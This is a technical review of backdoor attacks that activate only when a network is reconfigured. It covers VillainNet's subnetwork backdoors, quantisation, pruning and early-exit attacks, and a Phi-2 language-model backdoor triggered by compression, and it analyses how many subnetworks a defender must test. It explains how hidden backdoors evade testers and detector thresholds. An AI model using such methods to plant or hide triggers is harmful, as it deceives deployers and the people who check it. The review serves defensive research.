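The full appendix in a longer manuscript by Oygenblik and colleagues reports another set of attacks on the MobileNet-based network with GTSRB. Some of these used the same distance and settings as the main experiments, so they work as an informal repeat. Their ASR was 91.3% in the smallest target, 99.5% in the medium one and 99.1% in the largest, compared with 75.0%, 91.2% and 80.7% in the main comparison.

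The weak results on traffic signs may therefore have been bad luck in training. When the repeat targeted the medium subnetwork, the backdoor was stronger in the target but also spread more. The average ASR among 100 sampled subnetworks was 12.5%, about twice the 6.03% in the main experiment. When runs vary this much, differences of a few points between one distance and another mean very little, and the paper gives no margins of error.

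The appendix also reports that training became less stable as the attack confined the backdoor more tightly, which limits how well an attacker can hide it. At the most demanding setting, training repeatedly failed to converge on the largest target. Training finished on the smallest target, but the sampled subnetworks' average clean accuracy was 90.3%, compared with 96.0% in the unpoisoned network. Oygenblik and colleagues suggest that a very sharp drop in ASR between the target and its neighbours makes the weights hard to optimise, because a small change in them causes a large change in the loss.

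### Released code and replication

In September 2025, Oygenblik and colleagues released an open 5.7-gigabyte package with the paper. According to *VillainNet Presented at CCS25* (Oygenblik, 2025), the conference's artifact committee awarded the package all three badges, for being available, working, and producing reproducible results.

Under ACM CCS's *Call for Artifacts*, the last badge requires the committee to obtain the paper's main results from the submitted materials, within an allowed tolerance. The badge is useful evidence that the reported attack exists and that the program does roughly what the paper describes. But the committee uses the authors' own program, so an error in the program's design would affect both the published and the reproduced results. The badge also doesn't cover other datasets or other kinds of super network. USC Information Sciences Institute's *Even Verified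 Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* makes a related distinction between reproducing published results and being able to build on them.

No independent replication or direct follow-up is known, so all the evidence for a backdoor confined to chosen subnetworks of a once-for-all network comes from one research group. On 26 January 2026, about two months after publication, the ACM's page for the paper listed 1,286 downloads and no citations.

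An attacker would not need unusual computing resources. Oygenblik and colleagues ran the complete evaluation in about 100 hours on a university cluster with eight Nvidia A40 processors. Understanding the selector would be harder, and the paper lists this requirement as a limitation. It assumes that a capable attacker could work out the selector's rules by reverse-engineering the system.

### The claims about self-driving cars

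The paper's running example is a car that recognises road signs with a super network. In a storm, the car drives slowly and has time to use a large, accurate subnetwork. In sunshine, it drives faster and switches to a small, quick one. An attacker who puts a backdoor only in the large subnetwork could cause errors in storms that tests in good weather would miss.

A press statement of January 2026, Georgia Tech's *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles*, went much further. The experiments support only part of it:

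| Claim in the statement | What the experiments tested |
|---|---|
| Attackers gain control of the vehicle, and could hold passengers hostage and threaten a crash | Image classifiers that gave a wrong label when a square was present |
| Rainfall could set off the attack | Subnetworks that the researchers selected directly, with no weather data and no working selector |
| The flaw can affect any autonomous vehicle that runs on AI | Two once-for-all networks, on small images |
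| The attack succeeds 99% of the time once activated | ASRs from 75.0% to 99.9%, depending on the target |
| An attacker can hide it at any stage of development | Poisoned fine-tuning by someone who controls the training |

The claim about rain omits that the attacker must also get the trigger in front of the camera. In the paper's example, bad weather makes the car switch to the subnetwork with the backdoor, but that subnetwork still reads ordinary signs correctly. When the trigger is present, the immediate result is a misread sign, which doesn't let anyone steer the car. The misreading could be dangerous if the car acted on it, but how much it would matter depends on the rest of the driving software, which the experiments did not include. Neither the claim nor the paper names a car that uses a super network.

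Some press coverage added to the confusion. El Periódico's *Un “punto ciego” de la IA podría permitir a ciberdelincuentes secuestrar vehículos* (2026) described the attack as hiding malicious code, although the backdoor is in the weights. It also suggested that criminals might control cars remotely and change their destinations.

*BadNets* had attracted similar attention years earlier, but the reporting stayed closer to the experiment. Quartz's *Researchers built an invisible backdoor to hack AI’s decisions* also used the example of self-driving cars, and said a car might misread a stop sign with a Post-it note on it, which the researchers had tested with a real sign. The VillainNet experiments used only digitally added squares. An obvious next test would be to photograph a printed square in rain and sunshine, with a working selector choosing the subnetwork.

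## Experiments on backdoors that depend on how a network is reconfigured

VillainNet exploits the difference between the subnetwork that someone tests and the one that a device runs. The tested and deployed versions of an ordinary network can also differ, because engineers often round a network's weights, remove parts of it, or add points where it can stop early after downloading it. Several research groups have trained networks that behave normally as published and respond to a trigger only after such a change.

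Several groups have shown that a backdoor can depend on how a network is reconfigured. None of them used a super network, so their results don't show whether a backdoor can stay inside a few subnetworks.

### Rounding the weights

Networks usually store each weight as a 32-bit number. *Quantisation* rounds the weights to a coarser scale, often 8 bits, to save memory and time. It normally lowers accuracy only slightly, but an attacker can make the rounding errors add up.

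Suppose a trigger raises two inputs of a neuron by 10 each, and the neuron's weights for them are 0.16 and −0.14. The neuron's output rises by $1.6-1.4=0.2$. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 turns the weights into 0.2 and −0.1, and the output now rises by 1.0. Each weight moves by only 0.04, but both changes raise the output. An attacker can train the network so that this happens across many weights at once.

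Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, divide the work between three people. An attacker trains the network, a tester checks it for backdoors, and a deployer compresses it and checks only its accuracy. Let $f$ be the published network and $\hat f$ the compressed one. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, a triggered copy $T(x)$ and the attacker's label $t$, the attacker wants

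$$f(x)=y,\quad \hat f(x)=y,\quad f(T(x))=y,\quad \hat f(T(x))=t.$$

The attacker compresses a copy of the network at every training step and penalises any departure from these four goals. Only the last goal is harmful, and a tester who has only $f$ can't observe the resulting behaviour, even with the correct trigger.

Tian and colleagues tested backdoors designed to activate when a network is quantised, using three architectures on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The published networks classified 91.1% to 98.6% of triggered images correctly. After 8-bit quantisation, the average attack success rate (ASR) was between 73.9% and 99.9%, depending on the dataset and architecture. The attack was sometimes unreliable. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the ASR averaged 80.0% over five target classes, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points.

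*Qu-ANTI-zation* (Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues), also published in 2021, describes a similar attack and tests it at several levels of numerical precision. Its second dataset, Tiny ImageNet, has 200 classes. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

| Dataset | Architecture | 32 bits (as published) | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 29.3% | 30.8% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 11.3% | 99.2% | 100% |
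| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 9.2% | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.4% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet18 | 22.1% | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 0.4% | 96.8% | 97.1% |

A rate of about 10% on CIFAR-10 indicates no backdoor, because a tenth of the test images belong to the attacker's class. The 29.3% for VGG16 is well above that, so a tester who knew the trigger might have detected the backdoor before quantisation. The last result in the table is less useful to an attacker than it looks, because that network classified only 14.8% of clean images correctly at 4 bits.

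Rounding doesn't produce such jumps by accident. Hong and colleagues also quantised 40 networks with ordinary backdoors, and the attack success rate changed by 9.6 points on average.

The attacker needs to anticipate how the owner will quantise the network. Some tools use one rounding scale for a whole layer, and others use one for each channel. A backdoor trained for per-layer scales failed under per-channel scales, but one trained for per-channel scales worked under both. Quantisation tools may also need sample images to set the range of a network's internal values. When Tian and colleagues used photographs of house numbers to quantise a traffic-sign network based on VGG-16, the ASR fell from 88.1% to 56.5%. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes an attacker who avoids most of this guesswork by targeting the default settings of two standard conversion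 tools, TFLite and PyTorch Mobile.

Hong and colleagues removed their backdoor by fine-tuning the whole network on a small part of the training data before quantising it. Retraining only the last layer for a new task did not remove it. They also simulated federated training with 100 participants, five of them malicious. After about 350 rounds of attack, the shared network's ASR had risen from 20% to 81% at 4 bits but stayed below 20% at full precision. This gives some support to Oygenblik and colleagues' untested suggestion that a compromised device could put a backdoor in a federated super network.

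### Removing filters

*Pruning* makes a network smaller by deleting weights or whole filters. Tian and colleagues' backdoors reached an average ASR of 89.5% to 99.4% at an overall pruning rate of 30%. Backdoors trained for exactly that rate were often much weaker at other rates. To cover rates from 30% to 50%, the attacker trained at every step against three copies of the network, pruned at 30%, 50% and a random rate in between. The ASR then stayed above 89% throughout that range, except for VGG-16 on GTSRB, where it was 65% at the lower end.

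Of the changes in this section, pruning is the most like choosing a narrower subnetwork. Tian and colleagues deleted the filters with the smallest total absolute weight, and once-for-all training uses much the same measure to decide which channels a narrow layer keeps. They did not fine-tune the network after pruning, so deleting the filters was enough to activate the backdoor, which means those filters must have been suppressing it. This makes it more plausible that VillainNet confines a backdoor to the smallest subnetwork by using the extra weights in larger subnetworks to cancel it. But the pruning attack had to keep the backdoor dormant only in the published network, whereas VillainNet has to do so in a great many subnetworks.

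### Testing the compressed network

As a defence, Tian and colleagues recommend testing the network in the form that will run. They ran two detectors, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, before and after compression. MNTD is a classifier trained on thousands of example networks, half of which had backdoors. The table gives the probability that a detector scores a backdoored network as more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. All the networks were trained on CIFAR-10.

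| Compression | Architecture | MNTD before | MNTD after | Neural Cleanse before | Neural Cleanse after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning, rate known to attacker | VGG-16 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Pruning, rate known to attacker | ResNet-18 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Pruning, rate known to attacker | MobileNet | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Pruning, rate unknown | VGG-16 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
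| Pruning, rate unknown | ResNet-18 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Pruning, rate unknown | MobileNet | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 8-bit quantisation | VGG-16 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.48 | Not tested |
| 8-bit quantisation | ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.60 | Not tested |
| 8-bit quantisation | MobileNet | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.52 | Not tested |

Testing the compressed network clearly helps, but both detectors did poorly on VGG-16 when the attacker had prepared for a range of pruning rates. The numbers are also coarse, since the MNTD comparisons before compression used only five backdoored and ten clean networks for each setting. Tian and colleagues did not run Neural Cleanse on quantised networks because it relies on gradients, which rounding reduces to zero almost everywhere.

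On traffic signs, MNTD also scored networks backdoored with one version of the attack as less suspicious than clean ones, with values as low as 0.01. Tian and colleagues found that clean networks trained with compression in mind also received unusually low scores, so the detector was apparently responding to the unusual training rather than the backdoor. Super networks are also trained in an unusual way, so a detector built from ordinary networks might misjudge their subnetworks similarly.

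### Language models

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, reproduced the quantisation and pruning attacks on image classifiers. They also tested *low-rank approximation*, which compresses a network by replacing a matrix of weights with one built from fewer independent patterns. The last layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier has ten outputs and so at most ten such patterns. Reducing these to eight raised the ASR from about 10% to between 96.2% and 98.4% in three architectures, while clean accuracy fell by less than one point.

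The language-model experiments used Phi-2, a small model, to answer questions about a given text. The trigger was a word fragment in the question, and the backdoor added a chosen fragment to the answer. The experiments compared the hidden backdoor with an ordinary one, which was always active.

| State of Phi-2 | Hidden backdoor: clean accuracy | Hidden backdoor: ASR | Ordinary backdoor: clean accuracy | Ordinary backdoor: ASR |
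|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 90.0% | 32.0% | 91.0% | 100% |
| After 20% pruning | 64.5% | 99.3% | 88.5% | 100% |
| Before low-rank approximation | 84.0% | 45.5% | 91.5% | 100% |
| After reducing rank from 2,560 to 1,500 | 77.5% | 86.0% | 92.0% | 100% |

Compression strengthened the backdoor, but the backdoor was poorly hidden even beforehand. Before compression, the model already gave the attacker's answer to 32% of the triggered questions in one experiment and 45.5% in the other. Pruning then lowered its clean accuracy by 25.5 points, which a deployer who measured accuracy would notice. The model with an ordinary backdoor lost 2.5 points. These results show that the attack can work on a language model, but not yet that it is as well hidden there as on image classifiers. For quantisation, Evans and Tanner also cite a 2024 demonstration by Egashira and colleagues.

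They also estimated how much compression is safe for a given input. Let $\gamma$ be the lead of the correct class's score over the next highest, $\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert_2$ the overall size of the change in the weights, and $L$ a measure of how strongly the scores for this input respond to such changes. Compression can change the prediction only if

$$\gamma\le\sqrt{2}\,L\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert_2.$$

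For one image and a ResNet18 with a pruning backdoor, $\gamma$ was 2.55. At 10% pruning the right-hand side was 1.61, which is below $\gamma$, so the prediction could not change. At 11% it was 5.40 and the guarantee no longer applied, although the prediction did not change until 17%. The guarantee depends on an estimate of $L$. It also covers only a single image, so the owner would still need triggered images to learn anything about the backdoor.

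It would probably be of little use for a super network. The smallest subnetwork in the VillainNet experiments keeps 2.16 million of the largest one's 6.10 million weights. Leaving out 65% of the weights is a far larger change than pruning 10%, so the right-hand side would almost certainly exceed any realistic lead.

### Adding early exits

An early-exit network has small extra classifiers attached to its intermediate layers. If one of them classifies an image with enough confidence, the network outputs that prediction and skips the remaining layers. A phone can run the first few layers and send only the harder images to a server.

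In *Mind Your Heart*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) put a backdoor in a standard network. The backdoor becomes active when the network's new owner adds exits. The attacker first attaches temporary exits to the first 80% of the layers, then changes those layers so that every exit gives the attacker's label to triggered images. Further training keeps the network's final answer normal. The attacker then removes the temporary exits and publishes the network. The owner trains new exits on clean data, but these exits take the same intermediate values as input, and in those values a triggered image already resembles the attacker's class.

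The table shows the ASR before and after conversion. The ranges cover six choices of where the owner places the first exit. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs.

| Dataset | ResNet-56 | VGG-16 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8% → 80.1–84.6% | 0.1% → 77.9–95.9% | 0.7% → 57.8–79.3% |
| SVHN | 1.8% → 94.8–98.4% | 0.0% → 98.4–99.9% | 0.0% → 40.5–99.1% |
| GTSRB | 0.7% → 85.4–93.4% | 0.0% → 90.5–94.7% | 0.1% → 52.3–64.2% |
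| Tiny ImageNet | 0.0% → 87.1–87.2% | 0.5% → 92.7–93.1% | 0.0% → 41.1–99.8% |

The attacker did not know where the exits would go, and for MobileNet their position mattered a great deal.

However, the published networks were not entirely normal. VGG-16 classified 88.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 67.4% of triggered ones. Dong and colleagues attribute this drop to the trigger, a 7×7 checkerboard, hiding part of the picture. But the trigger covers less than 5% of the image, in one corner, and they don't report its effect on a clean network. A tester who had the trigger might therefore see that something was wrong even though the ASR was near zero.

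Dong and colleagues ran three detectors on the published networks. STRIP and DF-TND, which looks for inputs that strongly activate the network's neurons, found no backdoor. Neural Cleanse's scores were all below its usual threshold of 2, though one was 1.998. Tian and colleagues found that this threshold wrongly flagged six of ten clean MobileNets, so it is not very dependable. Dong and colleagues did not report running any detector on the converted networks, so their results don't show whether testing the deployed form would have exposed this backdoor.

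They also tried to remove the early-exit backdoor before conversion. The ASR was still between 53.1% and 99.5% after fine-tuning, and between 46.8% and 99.9% after a method designed to unlearn backdoors. Fine-tuning had, however, removed Hong and colleagues' quantisation backdoor. This may be because a quantisation backdoor depends on a delicate pattern of rounding errors, which any further training disturbs, whereas the early-exit backdoor is part of how the network represents triggered images.

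### Making the network do more work

A backdoor can increase a network's computation instead of causing a particular wrong label. *The Dark Side of Dynamic Routing Neural Networks* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents EfficFrog, an attack of this kind on early-exit networks. The attacker trains the intermediate exits to give every class about the same probability when the trigger is present. No exit then reaches the confidence needed to stop, so the network continues through its later layers.

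With EfficFrog, triggered images passed through an average of 2.92 to 4.56 blocks of layers, depending on the architecture, dataset and amount of poisoned data. With two ordinary label-changing backdoors, they passed through only 1.01 to 1.13, because those backdoors make the network confident enough in the wrong answer to stop at the first exit. On clean images, the network with the EfficFrog backdoor was about as accurate as a clean network and used about as much computation.

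EfficFrog has no target label, and its training doesn't require the correct label on triggered images. The experiments therefore show that an attacker can manipulate how much computation the network uses, but not that its answers stay correct. ASR can't measure an attack with no target label, so a tester would need to compare the number of operations used with and without the trigger.

The attack doesn't transfer directly to the super network systems described earlier, because the selectors in Dynamic-OFA and SuperServe respond to processor load or waiting requests, not to what an image shows. A trigger in an image therefore could not make them choose a larger subnetwork, though it might in a system that chooses a subnetwork according to how difficult each image looks.

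### When compression destroys the trigger

*Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (Li, Chen and Chen, 2026) studies the compression of images rather than networks. The attacker publishes poisoned images, which are compressed with JPEG or a similar format before anyone trains on them. Many nearly invisible triggers consist of fine detail, which such formats discard. Stronger compression greatly reduced the attack success rate in networks trained on the images.

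Li and colleagues then describe ways to encode the images that preserve the trigger, so JPEG compression is not a reliable defence. Their work concerns whether a backdoor gets into a network, not which form of the network activates it. VillainNet's attacker controls the training and can therefore use uncompressed images.

### Comparison with super networks

The cases differ mainly in how many forms a network can take and when someone chooses between them.

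| Case | Possible forms | Who chooses | Can an inspector test the form that will run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | A few common precisions, with several rounding schemes | Owner, before deployment | Yes, after conversion |
| Pruning or low-rank approximation | Very many, because each layer can have its own setting | Owner, before deployment | Yes, after compression |
| Adding early exits | About 4.2 million sets of exits for ResNet-56 | Owner chooses the exits; each image then determines where the network stops | Yes, including every exit |
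| EfficFrog | One stopping point per exit | Each image | Yes, but only by measuring cost with the trigger present |
| Super network, one subnetwork exported | Up to $2\times10^{19}$ | Owner, before deployment | Yes, after export |
| Super network with a selector | As many as the selector can choose | Selector, during use | Only if the inspector knows every subnetwork it can choose |

(ResNet-56 has 22 possible positions for an exit in Dong and colleagues' design, which gives $2^{22}-1$ combinations.)

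The number of possible forms of a network matters less than the number that will run. A deployer can prune a network in millions of ways but ends up with one file, and can test it. The same is true of an owner who exports a single subnetwork from a super network, and Tian and colleagues' advice applies there with little change.

Testing the forms of a network that will actually be used is harder when a selector switches subnetworks during use, or when developers cut their own sizes out of a published model, as Gemma 3n allows. The publisher then can't know which forms to test, and a developer who trusts the publisher's test is in the same position as the deployer in Tian and colleagues' study.

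The success rates measured for compression attacks don't apply to attacks on subnetworks. A compression attack has to make the published network behave differently from its compressed versions, and the two can differ in every weight. This is harder to do with subnetworks that share most of their weights. The conflicting results on fine-tuning are also hard to apply, because a subnetwork backdoor might behave like the backdoors in either set of results.

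An owner may also combine these changes, for example by exporting a subnetwork and then quantising it for a phone. Tests at 32 bits would miss a backdoor that appears only in that subnetwork and only at 8 bits. None of these experiments tested such a combination.

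## How many subnetworks a defender must test

A defender who can't test every subnetwork of a super network must choose which ones to test and how many. Oygenblik and colleagues estimate that a defender would need 66 tests on average to find VillainNet, and 250 for the best-hidden version. Both figures depend on what counts as finding a backdoor. The paper names three existing detectors, Neural Cleanse, ABS and AEVA, that could find an ordinary backdoor in any subnetwork of a poisoned super network.

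### Reconstructing the smallest trigger

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, presents a three-step test for backdoors based on how much of each image must change for a network to give every image the same label. Making a clean network label every image "speed limit" would normally require changing a large part of each image. If a network has a backdoor for that label, changing a patch about the size of the trigger is enough.

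The first step takes one class $t$ and searches for the smallest patch that makes the network give label $t$ to images from all the other classes. The patch consists of a pattern of colours $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone and 1 replaces it completely. Using a set of clean images $x$, the search solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ CE\big(t,\,f((1-m)x+m\Delta)\big)+\lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

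The first term is small when the network outputs $t$. The second is the sum of the mask values, so it grows with the size of the patch. The program adjusts $\lambda$ as it runs so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images.

The second step repeats this search for every class, and the third checks whether any class has an unusually small patch. Suppose a network has five classes and their patches have sizes 12, 60, 70, 75 and 85. The median is 70, and the sizes differ from it by 58, 10, 0, 5 and 15. The median of these differences is 10, which Neural Cleanse multiplies by 1.4826 to get a unit comparable to a standard deviation. The smallest patch is $58/14.8=3.9$ of these units below the median. Neural Cleanse flags any class more than 2 units below, so it flags this one but not the class with the next smallest patch, which is 0.7 units below.

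In tests by Wang and colleagues, all six backdoored networks scored above 3, and their clean counterparts all scored below 2. In a backdoored face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, their method also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor. Testing that network took 14.6 seconds per class on one Titan X processor, or 5.2 hours in total.

### Stimulating individual neurons

Neural Cleanse sometimes finds the wrong patch. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, ran it on a network with a backdoor that made it classify any image with a yellow rectangle as an airplane. Neural Cleanse recovered something close to the rectangle in 60% of runs and a pattern that looked like a wing in the other 40%, depending only on the random starting point. It was also less reliable on large triggers. In one CIFAR-10 network, it found every trigger that covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those that covered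 6%, and none that were larger.

ABS starts by feeding an ordinary image into the network, setting one neuron to a series of increasing values, and recording every class's score at each value. A neuron is suspicious if increasing its value strongly raises the same class's score whatever the image shows.

A benign neuron can also behave this way if it responds to a distinctive feature such as a wing. ABS therefore searches for a change to the image that activates the suspicious neuron. It reports a backdoor only if that change consistently makes the network give the same label to images from other classes.

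Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 networks with backdoors and 144 without. In most settings it found over 90% of the backdoors, using only one image per class. They also scanned 30 downloaded networks of unknown safety and found suspicious behaviour in at least one.

ABS assumes that a single neuron is enough to raise the target class's score, which could make it useful on a super network. If wider subnetworks use their extra channels to cancel a backdoor, raising one compromised channel by itself would not activate the channels that cancel it. ABS might then find a suspicious neuron even in a subnetwork where the backdoor doesn't work. Its second step would probably dismiss that neuron, because the real trigger would also activate the cancelling channels. This is a prediction from the method's design, not an experimental result.

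### Using only the network's labels

Neural Cleanse and ABS both need the model's weights. *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) assumes that the tester has 40 images for each class and can only submit images and read the resulting labels.

For each class, AEVA looks for a small change that would make an image receive that label. It can't calculate gradients without the weights, so it submits many randomly altered copies of the image and uses the returned labels to estimate which changes help. The change tends to be spread over the whole image in a clean class, but in a class with a backdoor it is often concentrated on the few pixels where the trigger would go. AEVA measures the highest peak in the change, takes the maximum over several images, and applies the same kind of outlier test as Neural Cleanse, but looks for unusually large values.

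Detection needs several images because the peak doesn't always appear. In one experiment, 47% of the peaks for the backdoored class were within the range for clean classes. If each image gave an independent result, the chance that none of ten images would reveal the backdoor would be $0.47^{10}$, or about 0.05%. Guo and colleagues report an overall detection accuracy of at least 86.7%.

AEVA can test a device without access to its weight file, but the tester would first need to lock the selector to one subnetwork. In a system like Dynamic-OFA, thousands of test images could keep the processor busy enough to make the selector switch subnetworks during the test. AEVA would then combine labels from several subnetworks as if they came from one.

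All three detectors assume that the network under test is the one that will run, and VillainNet is designed to exploit that assumption.

### The cost of testing at random

Suppose that a share $q$ of all subnetworks would reveal the backdoor if tested, and that a defender chooses subnetworks at random. Let $E$ be the average number of tests needed to find one. The first test always takes place, and with probability $1-q$ it finds nothing and the defender is back at the start. Therefore

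$$E=1+(1-q)E,\qquad\text{so}\qquad E=\frac{1}{q}.$$

An average is not a guarantee. The chance that $n$ tests all miss is $(1-q)^n$, so a defender who wants a 95% chance of finding the backdoor needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

| Share of subnetworks that reveal the backdoor | Average number of tests | Tests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.067 | 15 | 44 |
| 0.033 | 30 | 90 |
| 0.004 | 250 | 748 |

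The last column is roughly three times the middle one. A defender who stopped after the average number of tests would still miss the backdoor about 37% of the time. Oygenblik and colleagues describe their figures as the number of tests needed to detect the attack reliably, but in the case they refer to, 250 tests would detect it only 63% of the time.

At the speed Wang and colleagues measured, running Neural Cleanse on the 43 classes of GTSRB would take about ten and a half minutes per subnetwork. Testing 66 subnetworks would take 11.5 hours, and 748 would take 130 hours. These are rough estimates because the speed was measured on a different network and an older processor, but both totals are still much less than the 978 GPU hours that Sahni and colleagues needed to train a once-for-all network.

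The formulas also assume that the super network is very large. If only one of CompOFA's 243 subnetworks revealed the backdoor, a defender testing them at random without repeats would find it after 122 tests on average.

### Where the figure of 66 comes from

For each of the 12 attacks in their comparison of distances, Oygenblik and colleagues estimated $q$ by counting how many of the 1,000 sampled subnetworks were "detectable". The table gives these counts, with the average number of tests in brackets.

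| Target | No distance | FLOPs distance | Edit distance | Shared-parameter distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10 (100) | 44 (22.7) | 6 (167) | 13 (76.9) |
| Medium | 46 (21.7) | 67 (14.9) | 32 (31.2) | 28 (35.7) |
| Largest | 43 (23.3) | 66 (15.2) | 36 (27.8) | 4 (250) |

The figure of 66 is the average of the 12 numbers in brackets. The average count, 33 in 1,000, would give a $q$ of 0.033 and only about 30 tests. The average of 66 is higher because $1/q$ becomes very large when $q$ is very small. Three attacks account for about two thirds of the total tests, and eight need fewer than 36 each.

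Both calculations are correct, but the average of 66 tests applies to a defender who faces one of these 12 attacks at random. The attacks were chosen to compare distances and targets, and a real attacker would have no reason to choose among them at random. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would prefer the one that takes 250 tests.

That figure is uncertain because it is based on only four subnetworks. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 10 in 1,000, so a defender would need roughly 100 to 900 tests on average.

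The count can also change greatly when the attacker trains the network again. For their longer manuscript, Oygenblik and colleagues repeated the FLOPs-distance attack on the largest subnetwork and found no detectable subnetworks in a sample of 100. If 6.6% of subnetworks had been detectable, as in the published experiment, the chance of finding none would have been about 0.1%.

### What counts as detectable

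To decide whether a subnetwork is detectable, Oygenblik and colleagues calculate a score from its attack success rate (ASR):

$$Z=\frac{\text{ASR}-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average ASR in the unpoisoned super network, 3.34%, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the sampled subnetworks' ASRs after the attack. A subnetwork is detectable if $Z$ is above 2. The paper takes this threshold from Neural Cleanse, which applies it to the sizes of reconstructed patches.

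Measuring ASR requires the attacker's trigger, which a defender doesn't have. Neural Cleanse, ABS and AEVA are detectors that work without it. The published paper doesn't run these or any other real detector on a subnetwork, and the appendix to the longer manuscript also uses ASR. The figures of 66 and 250 are therefore estimates for a defender who already knows the trigger.

The threshold is also very low in some cases. In the attack that gives 250 tests, the reported variance of 0.153 corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 0.39 percentage points, so a subnetwork counts as detectable if its ASR is above $3.34+2\times0.39=4.12\%$, less than one point above normal. The highest ASR among the 1,000 samples was 11.1%, which means the trigger failed on 88.9% of images even in the most affected subnetwork. Neural Cleanse searches for a patch that works on over 99% of images, and might well find nothing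 unusual in that subnetwork.

The threshold depends on $\sigma$, so it differs between attacks. For the medium target with FLOPs distance, the ASRs vary much more, which raises the threshold to 11.4%. A subnetwork with an ASR of 10% would count as detectable in the first attack but not in this one. By this measure, a backdoor that spreads unevenly can make each affected subnetwork look less detectable.

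If a real detector needed the trigger to work on at least half the images, none of the 1,000 sampled subnetworks would qualify in ten of the 12 attacks. The exceptions are the versions without a distance that targeted the smallest and medium subnetworks. If 0.3% of all subnetworks qualified, a sample of 1,000 would contain at least one about 95% of the time. The true share in those ten attacks is therefore probably lower, so a defender testing subnetworks at random would probably need more than 330 tests on average to find one.

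However, a low ASR doesn't prove that a detector would fail, because a detector doesn't have to find the attacker's exact trigger. For two backdoored face-recognition networks, Wang and colleagues reconstructed triggers that were 6 and 11 times smaller than the originals and in different parts of the image, yet still worked on over 97.5% of images. A subnetwork that barely responds to VillainNet's square might respond strongly to some other patch. Finding out would require running a detector on the poisoned subnetworks.

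### Testing what the selector can choose

Random testing makes sense when nobody knows which subnetworks will run. But the attacker in VillainNet has to know how the selector works, and the system's owner can usually learn this more easily than an attacker can. If Dynamic-OFA's look-up table had 20 entries, 20 tests would cover every subnetwork the selector can choose, however many others the weights contain.

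A backdoor in a subnetwork outside the table would have no effect unless someone changed the table. Oygenblik and colleagues expect deployed systems to choose subnetworks on the accuracy-latency frontier, so an attacker would want the backdoor there, and a defender should look for it there.

When time is short, it is sensible to test the smallest and largest subnetworks first. They are easy to identify, and a selector is likely to use them when the processor is very busy or nearly idle. All 12 attacks behind the figure of 66 targeted the smallest, medium or largest subnetwork, so testing those three would have covered every target. The backdoor was also much stronger in the targeted subnetworks. An attacker who expected those three tests would choose a different target, so they do not replace testing the full table.

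If the table is too long to test completely, the defender can choose subnetworks in proportion to how often they run. In the formulas, $q$ is then the share of running time during which a backdoored subnetwork is active. If that is 10%, the defender needs ten tests on average to find one, and 29 for a 95% chance of finding one. A backdoor that is active only 0.1% of the time would be much harder to find, but the attacker would also have fewer chances to use it.

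This argument is incomplete because rare conditions, such as the storms in the self-driving example, can be the ones that matter, and an attacker may be able to create them. The owner should therefore include rarely used entries in the tests, especially those meant for emergencies or heavy load.

Testing only the subnetworks a selector can choose also requires a fixed list of them. If a software update adds entries, someone has to test the new ones. When customers write their own selectors or extract subnetworks of custom sizes, the publisher has no such list, so the person who deploys the subnetwork is in the best position to test it.

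### False alarms

Every additional test is another chance to flag a clean network by mistake. Suppose a detector does this 5% of the time. If a defender runs it on 66 clean subnetworks and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{66}\approx0.97.$$

The defender should expect about three false alarms, so a single alarm would be poor evidence of a backdoor. With only three tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 14%.

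An error rate of 5% may be optimistic for the compact networks used on phones, given how often Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged Tian and colleagues' clean MobileNets. Other detectors also make mistakes. The detector in *Universal Litmus Patterns Revealing Backdoor Attacks in CNNs* (Kolouri, 2020) scored 0.96 on traffic signs, where 1 would mean that it always ranked backdoored networks as more suspicious than clean ones.

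A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real backdoors. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% across 66 independent tests, each test could wrongly flag only about one clean network in 1,300. If the detector catches a revealing subnetwork with probability $d$, the average number of tests needed rises from $1/q$ to $1/(qd)$. With $q=0.033$ and $d=0.8$, the average rises from 30 to 38, and a 95% chance of detection requires 112 tests instead of 90.

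Following up each alarm may be better than making the first test stricter. Neural Cleanse and ABS both produce a possible trigger, which the defender can test on other subnetworks by adding it to images. This is much faster than running the detector again, because each subnetwork only has to classify the images. If the trigger works reliably in a few related subnetworks and fails in the rest, the defender has a reason to investigate further. If it works in all of them, it could be an ordinary backdoor that has spread, or a natural feature such as a wing. Testing it on a separately trained clean network would help distinguish the two.

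### How shared weights change the calculation

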